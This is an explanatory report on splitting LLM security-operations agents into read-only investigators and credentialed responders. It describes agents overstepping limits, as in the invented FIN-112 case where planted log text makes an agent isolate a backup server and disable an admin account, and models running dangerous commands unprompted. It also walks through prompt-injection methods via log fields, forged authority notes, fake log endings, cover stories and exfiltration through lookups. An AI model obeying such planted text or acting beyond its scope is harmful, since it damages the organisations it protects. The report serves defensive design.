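# Separating read-only investigation agents from response agents that hold credentials

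## What do investigation agents and response agents do?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. SOCs increasingly give part of this work to programs built on large language models. An investigation agent reads the records of an incident and reports what happened, but cannot change the systems it examines. A response agent can trigger changes, such as cutting a computer off from the network or disabling an account. One program could do both jobs, but the argument for separating them begins with the fact that attackers write part of the records.

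### The work of a SOC

MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American non-profit, describes the security operations centre (SOC) as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. A SOC works from telemetry, meaning logs, alerts and event records, and according to MITRE most organisations generate more of it than a SOC can process. A web server writes a line for each request, and a Windows machine can write an event for each failed login. Much of the rest comes from endpoint agents, small programs that run on each laptop or server, send data about it to a central console and carry out the console's commands. Common Criteria's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)*, a set of certification requirements for such products, uses the term "Host Agent" for this program. Endpoint agents share the word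 "agent" with investigation and response agents, but they don't need a language model.

Telemetry flows into a log search system called a SIEM (security information and event management). According to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance on the Australian government's cyber security site, a SIEM gathers logs from across the network, compares them with rules and a baseline of ordinary activity, and raises an alert when something looks unusual. Many alerts are false. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Atani, 2025) describes the usual staffing pattern, in which junior analysts sort the alerts and pass the serious ones to more experienced colleagues, who investigate in depth. The number of alerts wears the junior analysts down, and investigation agents mostly take over this reading and sorting.

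Once the analysts confirm an intrusion, they try to stop it from spreading. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, calls this containment and gives as examples quarantining malware and moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. Playbook software, or SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), can do some of this automatically by running a fixed sequence of steps when a given kind of event occurs. The Australian guidance lists quarantining systems, blocking traffic and revoking credentials among those steps. It also warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident, isolate the systems involved and disrupt the organisation's own services. An attacker who could choose the target could therefore use containment to do damage.

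### Tools and credentials

A language-model agent is a model that calls tools in a loop. Ordinary software sends the model a text that holds its instructions, the task and a description of the available tools. The model answers with a structured request, say a search for one computer's events over the last day. The software runs the search, appends the result to the text and sends the whole thing back to the model. The loop continues until the model produces a report instead of another request. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, built an agent of this kind to test how cloud debugging assistants handle hostile logs. It had three tools for reading and two for running commands, and a conversation could last up to eight turns. (Shah's test software intercepted the commands, so nothing actually ran.)

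The model produces only text, which the software around it turns into calls to other systems, such as the endpoint console or the directory that holds the company's accounts. Those systems carry out a call only if it comes with a credential (a password, key or token that they accept as proof of permission). *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025), a trade-press article, describes the typical "AI analyst" as a chat window backed by a model, a set of tools and one or more service accounts (accounts that belong to a program instead of a person) with real permissions.

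Patel describes an unnamed financial firm whose AI analyst queried human-resources and payroll data during a phishing investigation to "gather full employee context". Nobody had approved the query, but it went through because the credential covered that data. The story illustrates the mechanism better than it shows how common the problem is.

Investigation agents and response agents differ mostly in the credentials attached to their tool calls, and the same model could do either job. Giving a model command tools and telling it only to investigate is a weaker separation. Most of the eight models that Shah tested followed such an instruction nearly all the time, but one kept running commands that Shah had planted in the logs.

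### How an attacker's text reaches the model

Prompt injection is text placed in material that a model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. It can work because the model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is examining as one stream of text. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the underlying failure to separate instructions from data "instruction boundary collapse". Operators can wrap the log fields in tags and warn the model that everything inside is data. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested attacks on one small and fairly old model and found that such measures lowered the average success rate of the attacks, but not to zero.

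Someone who wants to inject text into a shopping assistant first has to get it onto a page that the assistant will later fetch. In a SOC the attacker can skip that step, because the defender's own systems collect the text. Pandey and Bhujang list the fields that an outsider fills in simply by sending traffic:

- the address that a web request asks for, and the body of the request;
- the user-agent string, in which a browser identifies itself and into which the sender can put anything;
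- the domain name in a lookup;
- the username in a login attempt, which the server records even though the login fails.

Servers routinely log these things, and a SOC can hardly stop them, since removing the hostile parts of the traffic would make the logs poor evidence. Shah adds error messages to the list. When a user's input makes an application fail, the application typically writes that input to its error log, so a user with no special access can get text in front of a debugging agent. Pandey and Bhujang also point out that a single request can carry both the attack and the instruction to overlook it. The SOC's filtering also helps the attacker a little, because hostile requests set off alerts, and alerts determine which records the agent reads.

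*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a post by a consultant at the security services company LevelBlue, shows how easily an attacker can plant instructions in logs that a model will read. The consultant put instructions into a user-agent string, the username of a remote login attempt, and a failed Windows login. Documentation the consultant found limited Windows usernames to 20 characters, but when the consultant entered 120 characters in the username field and 120 in the domain field, the event record kept all 240. With an instruction in those two fields, the model's summary gave the wrong source address and named an unrelated payroll workstation. LevelBlue reported the field lengths to Microsoft, whose response team decided that they did not need immediate servicing. The post is a proof of concept that prints one response per example and removes the models' names, so it can't be used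 to estimate how often the attack works.

Tenable (2025), a security company, found the same route in a commercial product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist. Text in a user-agent header could end up in a log entry and steer the assistant when a customer asked it to summarise that log. SecurityWeek reports that Google has since patched the flaw.

It is less clear how much of an injected message survives processing by a real SOC's systems. Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs, and they note that real pipelines truncate and reformat fields in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. A poster on the AI Village site, for the 2026 DEF CON security conference, catalogues the attacker-written fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM and reach the agents built on top of it.

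### The threat model

Designs that separate investigation from response assume a threat model in which the attacker can write to some of the telemetry and knows or guesses that a language model will read it. The attacker has no defender credentials, which are the ones the SOC's own tools use to act. The attacker also cannot alter the policy code, the ordinary software that decides whether an action may run.

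Pandey and Bhujang assume a weaker attacker, who is remote and has no credentials, no access to the internal network and no way to change stored log entries. That is a sensible minimum, but a SOC spends much of its effort on intruders who are already inside. An intruder who controls one computer can write into more of the telemetry than a remote attacker can. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, for instance, Nakajima (2026) planted text in the scheduled tasks of a compromised Windows machine. The intruder may also have an employee's password, which opens that employee's mail and files. It does not count as a defender credential because it does not let the intruder isolate a host or disable somebody else's account.

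The two exclusions matter because splitting the agents protects against neither case. An intruder with the SOC's administrator password could disable accounts directly, without going through a model, and one who could edit the policy code could delete the rule that blocked them. A SOC has to guard its passwords and its code by other means.

### One incident in the hands of a single agent

In this example, a company has 4,000 hosts (laptops and servers) and 5,000 accounts. One morning the log search system raises an alert because the account m.osei, which belongs to an accountant, has signed in from an unfamiliar country, and shortly afterwards the accountant's workstation, FIN-112, has begun copying files to an outside address. The SOC opens an incident record that names only that workstation and that account, both of which an intruder controls.

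The intruder expects an investigation, so from FIN-112 they try to log in to an internal server with an invented username that contains a message. In it, the intruder claims that the security staff have approved the activity on FIN-112 as a test, that the real trouble lies with the backup server, BKP-01, and the head of IT's account, r.lind, and that somebody should shut both off immediately. LevelBlue's 240 characters would be enough for this message. The login fails, and the server records the attempted username.

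Suppose now that a single agent reads the logs, and that its credentials carry administrator rights over every endpoint and every account.

1. The software hands the model the alert, with the instruction to investigate and contain.
2. The model requests the day's events for FIN-112. The result holds the foreign sign-in, the file copying and the failed login, with the message in its username field.
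3. The model takes the message for guidance from the security staff and requests the isolation of BKP-01. The software forwards the request to the endpoint console along with the administrator credential. The console checks that the credential is valid and that it covers BKP-01, which it does, as it covers all 4,000 hosts. The endpoint agent on BKP-01 drops its network connections.
4. The model requests that the directory disable r.lind. The directory makes the same kind of check, and disables the account.
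5. The model writes its report: approved test, no threat on FIN-112, incident closed.

The intruder still controls FIN-112 and m.osei, while the company has lost its backup server and its head of IT cannot sign in. Nobody guessed a password, and the console and the directory both worked as designed. They checked whether the credential permitted the action but could not check what had prompted it. Security engineers have long called this pattern the confused deputy. The incident justified action on two objects, but the credential gave access to 9,000.

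The example is invented, but researchers have produced its parts separately. Nakajima connected an investigation agent to Velociraptor, a tool for examining and controlling endpoints. In an isolated laboratory, planted text produced three results: the agent reported that it had found no threat, wrongly flagged a harmless Windows task as a threat, and ran commands on another machine. In Shah's experiments, one model justified an injected command that would have widened an account's permissions with the words "The resolution is documented in the logs". Not every model would follow the message in the username. Shah found that models ranged from never executing the injected command as written to executing it in most trials. A SOC cannot easily predict how an agent it buys will respond to an untested message, but it can decide in advance what the agent can reach if it follows one.

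### The separated design

Patel advises SOCs to separate "read, reason, recommend" from "take action", with a person approving each step in between. A more elaborate design splits the single agent's work between an investigation agent and a response agent, and leaves decisions about permission to ordinary code. The investigation agent reads the telemetry with read-only credentials and passes on its findings, either as free text or as typed fields such as a host name and a verdict. The response agent uses the findings to write a proposal, a structured request that names one action and one target. A policy check, which is code outside either model, compares the proposal with the action allowlist (the complete list of actions the response side may take) and the incident scope (the hosts, accounts and other objects that the incident record opens to action), and refuses anything outside them.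 If the proposal passes, the system issues a scoped credential, which expires soon and works only for that action on that target, and the endpoint console or the directory then carries out the action. In the example, the policy check refuses a proposal to isolate BKP-01 because the incident record names only FIN-112 and m.osei. The check does not stop the false verdict, because an incident can be closed as harmless without a proposal.

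## What do older security designs teach about splitting powers?

The separated design takes most of its ideas from work on operating systems and network servers, some of it fifty years old. That work dealt with ordinary programs, which follow their code even when the code is wrong. An attacker can also persuade a language model, so some of the old ideas carry over to a SOC better than others.

### Least privilege and separation of privilege

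Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for software that controls access to data. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit after somebody misuses a privilege.

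Separation of privilege concerns how many parties must agree before something happens. Saltzer and Schroeder credit R. Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. When different people or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people each give the correct command.

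A system can follow least privilege without separation of privilege, or the reverse. Suppose the company in the earlier example gives an agent a credential that can only isolate FIN-112. That satisfies least privilege, but one deceived agent can still cut the accountant off. Suppose instead that the agent keeps its administrator credential for all 4,000 hosts, and the endpoint console waits for an analyst to confirm each action. That satisfies separation of privilege, but an attacker who gets one bad request past a tired analyst can still take down any machine in the company.

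The SOC design applies least privilege by taking write access away from the investigation agent and narrowing a credential to one host. It applies separation of privilege by requiring both a model's proposal and a policy check's agreement. The second requirement only helps if the same false input can't satisfy both. If the response agent and the approving analyst both rely on the investigation agent's summary, the message in the username field may mislead all three. The policy check relies on the incident record, which the message doesn't change, so the check remains independent as long as no model that reads telemetry can edit that record.

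Three of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles turn up in the SOC design as well:

- Fail-safe defaults mean that access rests on explicit permission, as with an action allowlist. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. A mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, and perhaps nobody notices.
- Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective code small enough to inspect line by line, which is a reason to make the policy check short and dull.
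- Complete mediation means checking every access, and being suspicious of any scheme that remembers an earlier answer. A credential that still works after the incident has closed is a remembered answer.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Least privilege is harder to apply to a language-model agent than to an ordinary program. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent has no fixed program, so the privileges it needs depend on its current task. In their example, an agent needs write access to one comment box to comment on an issue in a software project, but no write access to summarise the same issue.

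A SOC is better placed than most users of agents to set these limits, because the incident record already names some hosts and accounts, and ordinary code can set the limits from that. If the investigation finds another compromised machine, the smallest sufficient set of privileges grows, and a person or a system has to decide whether to believe the finding.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

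1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Its engineers had altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features customers used, and it saved them in a file called (SYSX)STAT.
2. To make this possible, the engineers gave the compiler a permission called "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.
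3. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer typed (SYSX)BILL, the name of the file that held Tymshare's billing information.
4. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
5. The operating system saw that the compiler had its home files license and agreed. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

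The customer chose the file, and the compiler supplied the authority to write to it. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the license, with no way to state which one it was using. He also notes that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers added the license. Something similar happens when a SOC gives an assistant that only summarised logs access to the endpoint console. The part that reads usernames hasn't changed, but text in a username can now lead the assistant to take a server offline.

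In the earlier example, the intruder chose BKP-01 and the administrator credential supplied the authority, so the two cases match closely. They differ in how the name got in. Tymshare's customer typed a file name where the compiler expected one, and the compiler never mistook data for an instruction. A model immune to planted instructions could therefore still be a confused deputy. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent that ignores every instruction in its data may still take the arguments for its tool calls from that data. A forged log line that makes the backup server look like the source of the attack contains no instruction, but it could still get BKP-01 isolated.

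Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the directory didn't yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and a user with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare did add a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors". A SOC that starts from a broad credential and adds exceptions (never a backup server, never an executive's account) is accumulating conditions in the same way.

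His remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would hand over another for the debugging output. Each capability both identifies a file and permits writing to it. The customer has no capability for the billing file to hand over, and typing the file's name would not grant permission to write to it. The GNU free-software project notes that, more generally, the confused deputy can arise when designation and authorisation are separated.

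In a SOC, the incident record would give the response side capabilities for FIN-112 and m.osei. The string "BKP-01" in a log would then give it no authority over BKP-01. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a related point about today's agents, that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions its holder may take there, so security teams have to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. Few SOC tools use true capabilities, but a scoped credential has some of the same effect.

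Capabilities would prevent mistakes less reliably in a language model than in Hardy's compiler. The compiler would hold two capabilities, and its code would always use the statistics capability for statistics. A language model that holds capabilities for two incidents chooses between them by reading, so text from one incident might lead it to act on the other. Starting a fresh response agent for each incident removes that choice. Even then, an agent with a proper capability for FIN-112 can use it at the wrong moment or fail to use it.

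### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

SSH is a protocol for logging in to a computer over a network. An SSH server has to read data from strangers before it knows who they are. It also needs the powers of the superuser, the account that controls everything on a Unix system, to check passwords and start sessions for other people. OpenSSH, a free implementation of SSH, once did both jobs in the same process, so a bug in the code that read the data could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

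*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting the OpenSSH server into an unprivileged process and a privileged one. The paper calls this privilege separation, which sounds like Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege. That principle requires two keys, whereas this design has no second key and is based on least privilege. The unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. It runs under its own account, and the only part of the file system it can see is an empty directory where it can't create anything. The privileged process, called the monitor, keeps the superuser's powers. When the unprivileged process needs something it can't do itself, it sends the monitor a request that begins with a length and a type number. The monitor looks up the type in a fixed table and checks whether the request is valid at that point in the login.

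The order matters as much as the table. Provos and colleagues built the monitor as a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few defined states and accepts different requests in each:

1. At the start, the unprivileged process can make two requests, each of them once. It can ask for the numbers it needs to set up encryption, which sit in a file it can't open, and for a signature that proves the server's identity.
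2. Once that exchange has finished, it can ask only whether a username is valid.
3. After that it can ask the monitor to check a password or a cryptographic key.
4. If the check succeeds, the monitor starts a new process with that user's own privileges, and a different table of requests takes over.

The monitor shuts down if it receives a request that the current state doesn't allow. It also signs with the server's private key itself and returns only the signature, so an attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can't steal the key.

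After OpenSSH was split, 17,589 lines of code, or 67.7% of the total including outside encryption and compression libraries, ran without privilege. Counting only OpenSSH's own code, the unprivileged share was about three quarters. The monitor was 900 lines, but the privileged part was much bigger because it also needed authentication and cryptographic code. The authors estimated that two thirds of future programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra privilege. They called this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and it assumes that bugs are spread fairly evenly over the code.

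Better evidence comes from actual bugs. Provos and colleagues went through five known flaws and concluded that the design would have contained all of them:

- an integer overflow in a function that processed network packets;
- an error in the compression library zlib, which no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found;
- an error in the code for challenge-response logins;
- an off-by-one error in the code that manages channels within a session;
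- a bug in the handling of tickets from Kerberos, a network login system.

Any of the first three flaws could have let an attacker gain superuser powers without logging in. The channel and Kerberos bugs required a login, and the split would have limited an attacker who exploited them to the rights of the account they had logged in to. Some of the flaws were discovered only after the separated version was built, which makes the result more convincing than if the design had been fitted to known bugs.

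To split OpenSSH, Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and added around 3,000 new ones. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds after the split, compared with 0.775 before. The developers of OpenSSH have since made privilege separation mandatory. Provos and colleagues note that an attacker inside the unprivileged process can still use up the machine's resources, open network connections from it, or send malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug in the monitor.

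### Does the comparison hold for a SOC?

A response agent is a poor match for OpenSSH's monitor, although both hold the power in a design where a less privileged component reads hostile input. OpenSSH's monitor reads short messages with fixed meanings, so no username can make it skip the password check. A response agent reads findings, perhaps in plain English, and decides what to do about them, so the wording of a finding could sway its decision. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the weakness of a security check that only probably works: it may refuse 99% of unauthorised requests, but an attacker will look for the other 1%.

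The policy check is the part that resembles the monitor, so the response agent belongs on the unprivileged side with the investigator. It can make requests, but other software should hold the credential.

| OpenSSH | SOC design | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged process | Investigation agent | The agent can read a great deal |
| Request | Proposal | A language model writes the proposal |
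| Table of requests | Action allowlist | Allowed actions can hurt bystanders |
| State machine | Incident scope and status | The scope may grow during the incident |
| Monitor | Policy check and credential issuer | No password proves that a host is compromised |
| No counterpart | Response agent | It reads language and chooses |

McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta* (2026), an article from the security company Sophos, recommends a modern version of the monitor, which he calls a sealed tool endpoint. The agent picks a tool and fills in its parameters, while an isolated program holds the credential, makes the call in a fixed format and returns only the parsed result. He found no single project that offers the whole pattern. He also warns that a compromised agent can misuse a system without seeing the credential for it.

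OpenSSH offers a precedent for the handover between the two agents. When a user logs in, the old unprivileged process has to pass its working data to the new one, and an attacker may have corrupted that data. Provos and colleagues designed the monitor to pass the data along without unpacking it. The new process then unpacks it with only the rights of the user who logged in. The equivalent in a SOC is software that delivers the findings, without acting on their content, to a response agent that has no credential of its own.

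The comparison is weakest on the choice of target. A compromised SSH process can send the monitor any username, including the superuser's, but the monitor grants access only with the matching password or key, which it checks against records the attacker can't alter. The policy check can confirm that FIN-112 is in the incident record, but it has no similar way to verify that FIN-112 is compromised or that isolating it now is a good idea, so within the incident scope it has to rely on the model's judgment.

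The two systems also fail differently. Provos and colleagues hoped that a bug would harm only the attacker, who loses their own connection. Each connection has its own monitor, so shutting one down after a bad request doesn't affect other users. A SOC can't copy this, because if one out-of-scope proposal ended the automated response to an incident, an intruder would have a reason to provoke one, and a language model may produce one by mistake. The policy check should refuse the proposal, leave the incident open, and preferably alert a person.

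Even a permitted request can do harm in a SOC. Saltzer and Schroeder list three kinds of security violation: releasing information, modifying it, and denying its use to people entitled to it. Containment works by denying use. An SSH monitor that grants a valid login gives the user what they wanted, but a policy check that approves isolating a healthy machine helps the attacker by denying its use to legitimate users.

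### The Rule of Two

Meta, the company behind Facebook, has turned some of this thinking into a rule for language-model agents. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three and the agent can't start again with an empty context, Meta says it should at least work under supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, which may take a long time. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series on his weblog, discusses the rule alongside a paper by Nasr, Carlini and others, who attacked twelve published defences with methods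 that adapt to the defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

The single agent in the FIN-112 example has all three properties. Splitting it gives the investigation agent properties A and B, since it reads attacker-written telemetry and sensitive records, and gives the response agent B and C. Both then comply only if the investigation agent has no tool that sends data outside and the response agent receives no attacker-written text. Looking up a suspicious address with an outside service may count as sending data outside, and a free-text summary that quotes the username field would give the response agent property A.

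Meta counts properties for each agent and session, so two compliant agents can still form a chain that has all three. Meta advises breaking the attacker's path from A through B to C, but that path can run through the findings one agent passes to the other. McKerchar lists this as cross-agent injection, in which one agent's output carries the attacker's text to another. The dual-model pattern is meant to prevent this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that holds the tools.

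Willison liked the rule because his earlier warning, the "lethal trifecta", covered only data theft, while Meta's property C also includes harmful changes. But he objected that the original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", since an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter much, for instance inside a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, a response agent always has B because the endpoint console is highly sensitive. Because the agent also makes changes, a SOC can make it compliant only by keeping untrusted text out or by supervising it.

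McKerchar's practical reservation is that pilot projects fail when the constraints leave the agent unable to do anything useful. People want agents that read private data, take in outside content and act. He works for a security vendor and gives no figures, but the SOC is a fair example of his point, since a response agent that knows nothing about the intrusion can't respond to it.

Meta says that the rule doesn't replace least privilege, and that a user can defeat it by blindly confirming a warning. The rule also excludes what Meta calls lower-consequence results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. That may be reasonable for a shopping or travel assistant. In a SOC, though, the misinformation can be a false report that FIN-112 is clean, and an investigation agent with only A and B can write that report without breaking the rule.

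## What can an attacker still do through an investigator that cannot write?

An investigation agent that can't change anything can still reach wrong conclusions and pass on what it reads. An intruder who steers it may get a real attack recorded as harmless, get confidential data out of the company, or waste the SOC's time. But the agent can't take the backup server offline itself, as the agent in the FIN-112 example did.

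### What removing the write tools prevents

If the company removes the tool and the credential that let the single agent isolate BKP-01, the message in the username field may still lead the model to request the isolation. The software around the model has no matching function, so it returns an error. An agent with a more general tool, such as a command line, could try to reach the console that way, but a read-only credential doesn't permit isolation. The credential's limits therefore matter more than the list of tools, because the console enforces them whatever the model writes.

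Shah's LogJack experiments suggest how much there is to prevent. Shah planted 32 attacks in realistic cloud logs and error reports and ran each one five times against each of eight models, for 160 trials per model. In one attack, an error message about a refused permission included a "resolution", a command that would have given the application's account wide powers in the cloud. When the prompt told the models that they could run commands to investigate and fix problems, they executed the planted command word for word in 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) of trials. Six of the eight models ran planted commands that would have let the attacker execute code of their choosing.

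Sonnet's zero is only partly reassuring, because in 19.4% of trials it ran some other dangerous command that it had composed itself after reading the planted text. It never did so on harmless logs. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials even on harmless logs, so it was a hazard without any attacker. A read-only credential would stop all of these commands, whether the attacker or the model came up with them.

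Llama also kept running planted commands after Shah told it only to investigate and report, doing so in 30.0% of trials, compared with 0% to 1.9% for the other seven models. All eight still had their command tools, so this measures how well models obey an instruction, not what happens when the tools are removed. Shah argues that an agent that can only read logs and describe resources can't be exploited to gain privileges or run code, regardless of injection, but did not test such an agent.

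An investigator whose credential really is read-only cannot, almost by definition, change anything itself, but an attacker can still use it in two ways. If the agent reads a password and the attacker gets it to send the password out, the attacker can log in and gain privileges. A person, or a response agent that reads the findings, may also carry out a command that the investigator recommends.

### False verdicts

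Pandey and Bhujang studied a model that could only write text. They gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, three tasks: label a log entry, summarise it, or recommend a response. Each combination of attack, task and defence had 120 malicious logs, plus 80 harmless ones to expose a defence that simply called everything malicious. They planted four kinds of text:

- a plain order to ignore previous instructions;
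- a forged note from someone in authority, such as a SOC administrator who has whitelisted the entry;
- text that imitates the surrounding format, such as a fake end to the log followed by a final classification of "benign";
- an order dressed up as encoded text.

The plain order never changed a label, and the dressed-up order failed at every task. The forged note got 68% of malicious logs labelled benign when the model had no defence. The fake ending spoiled 96% of undefended summaries. The spoiled summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They hardly ever contained an explicit benign label, so software that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

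The defences were simple ones, starting with tags around the log fields and a warning. The second added a filter that removed suspicious keywords, and the third instead added a restriction to a few fixed answers. Average success over the four attacks fell as follows:

| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Tags and warning | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
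| Tags and keyword filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

The averages make the defences look more effective than they are, because two of the four attacks rarely worked and an attacker would use the other two. Under the strongest defence, the forged note still got 33% of malicious logs labelled benign, compared with 15% under tags alone, and the fake ending still spoiled 38% of summaries. A fixed list of answers limits how the model can express a mistake, but the model has already read the planted text and can still pick the wrong answer. A SOC therefore shouldn't rely on typed findings to prevent false verdicts.

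In the recommendation task, a successful attack made the model advise taking no action against a real attack. The fake ending succeeded on 39% of malicious logs with no defence, and the forged note succeeded on 20% even with the strongest defence. An analyst who follows that advice leaves the intruder in place, so the attack can work even if the agent has no write access.

These figures come from one older model that looked at each synthetic log entry on its own. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested newer models on a simulated company with 26 types of attack. The models received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and machines involved. Fixed strings such as "ignore previous instructions" almost never worked. They caused Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, to close one case wrongly, and they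 caused no wrong closures by Gemini 4.

Canale then had another model write the planted text, see only the verdict, and try again. The text fooled Flash-lite in 22% of the cases it had previously got right on the first attempt, and in 56% within eight attempts. It fooled Gemini 4 in 17% on the first attempt, and the rate was still 17% after four attempts. The first-attempt figures are closer to real conditions, since an intruder doesn't normally see the SOC's verdicts. Most attempts backfired and made the model call the activity malicious.

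The texts that worked were cover stories. In one, the attacker renamed a program so that its path described a debugging session that the engineering team had authorised for an urgent fix. In another, the attacker put a maintenance ticket number in the field where staff justify emergency access. Neither text contained an instruction, so a warning to treat every field as data wouldn't have helped. The model already did that and still accepted the false explanation, as a human analyst might. The useful check is to look up the ticket in a system that the attacker can't write to.

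The models also missed attacks when no attacker was trying to mislead them. Earlier stages of Canale's pipeline had detected 39 attacks, and flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of them, while Gemini 4 did so for 12. The models also removed about 90% of the false alarms, which is why a SOC would want them. Closing an alert changes only the SOC's own queue, but it means nobody will respond, so an investigation agent that can close alerts on its own has more power than "read-only" suggests.

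Canale's remedy is to let ordinary code decide beforehand which alerts the model may close. In the full pipeline, 102 of 127 detected attacks went to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, because the alerts were severe or had a high risk score. Gemini 4 judged the other 25 and missed none. On three further simulated companies it missed four, so the first result was partly luck. These results come from one author's preprint, and the simulation has better logging than most companies do, but the principle doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

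An attacker can also supply a false explanation for an investigation that is already going on. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, attacked agents that diagnose faults in IT systems, which is close to what a SOC's investigators do. The attack has five steps:

1. A program crawls the target's public website to find everything that accepts input.
2. It sends malformed requests with the planted text in every field it can change. On one test application, 120 requests left the text in 29 log and trace records.
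3. The errors trigger an alert, which wakes the agent. In the experiments the threshold was 100 errors within a minute.
4. The agent reads the logs and finds a plausible cause for the errors along with a fix. In one case the text blamed an outdated web server and recommended upgrading it from a particular software source, which the attacker would control.
5. The agent adopts the cause and the fix as its own conclusion.

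Across 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents recommended or carried out the attacker's fix 90% of the time. When Pasquini and colleagues attached the same fixes to ten standard injection phrases, none succeeded. The agents had a command line, but a recommendation was enough to count as a success, so much of the result would probably have held without it. The agents also added details that made the false cause more convincing to anyone reviewing the report. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and included it.

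Filters that search for injected text offer little protection here. Shah found that Microsoft's filter flagged one of the 32 planted attacks and Google's flagged none, although both recognised the same text outside a log. Pasquini and colleagues stopped all of their attacks with a program that replaces user-written fields with placeholders, so the agent sees "User#12" instead of the planted username. They argue that what users type rarely helps explain a fault, but that is less true in a SOC, where a hostile database command inside a web address may be the main evidence of the attack. The company in the example could safely hide a username that matches no account, but hiding every web address would remove evidence the investigator needs.

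### Disclosure through reads

Telemetry contains secrets that nobody meant to put there, such as passwords typed into the username box and session tokens in web addresses. An investigator may also have access to mail, files and staff records. An outsider benefits only if the agent reads the data and the data gets out.

An attacker can achieve the first part by planting text that steers the agent's queries. iHLS's *Researchers Reveal Three Hidden Vulnerabilities in Gemini*, a trade-press article on the flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, reports that text in a log could have made the assistant run unauthorised cloud queries, such as searches for publicly exposed assets. Such a query changes nothing, so a ban on writing would not stop it. But an outsider gains little unless the answer gets back to them.

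An attacker usually gets data out through a lookup. An investigator that finds a suspicious web address may fetch the page to check it. The request also sends information out, though the designers may well class it as reading. Suppose the message in the FIN-112 logs contains an address on the intruder's server and a claim that the agent must append the session reference to check it. When the agent fetches the page, the intruder's server records the session token. Looking up a domain name can be enough, even if the agent never fetches a page, because the query for a name under the intruder's domain goes to the intruder's name server, and the name can contain the secret.

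*Takedown* (2025), a study of coding agents, describes the web-fetch version of this attack and identifies one agent whose fetch tool needed no user approval. *Silent Egress* (2026) examines assistants that automatically fetch a preview of any link they encounter. Planted text caused an unintended outgoing request about 89% of the time. Checks on the assistant's answer missed 95.0% of the successful attacks because the answer looked ordinary. The study also covers attacks that split a secret over several requests. To catch these attacks, a SOC has to monitor the agent's network traffic, since its reports won't reveal much.

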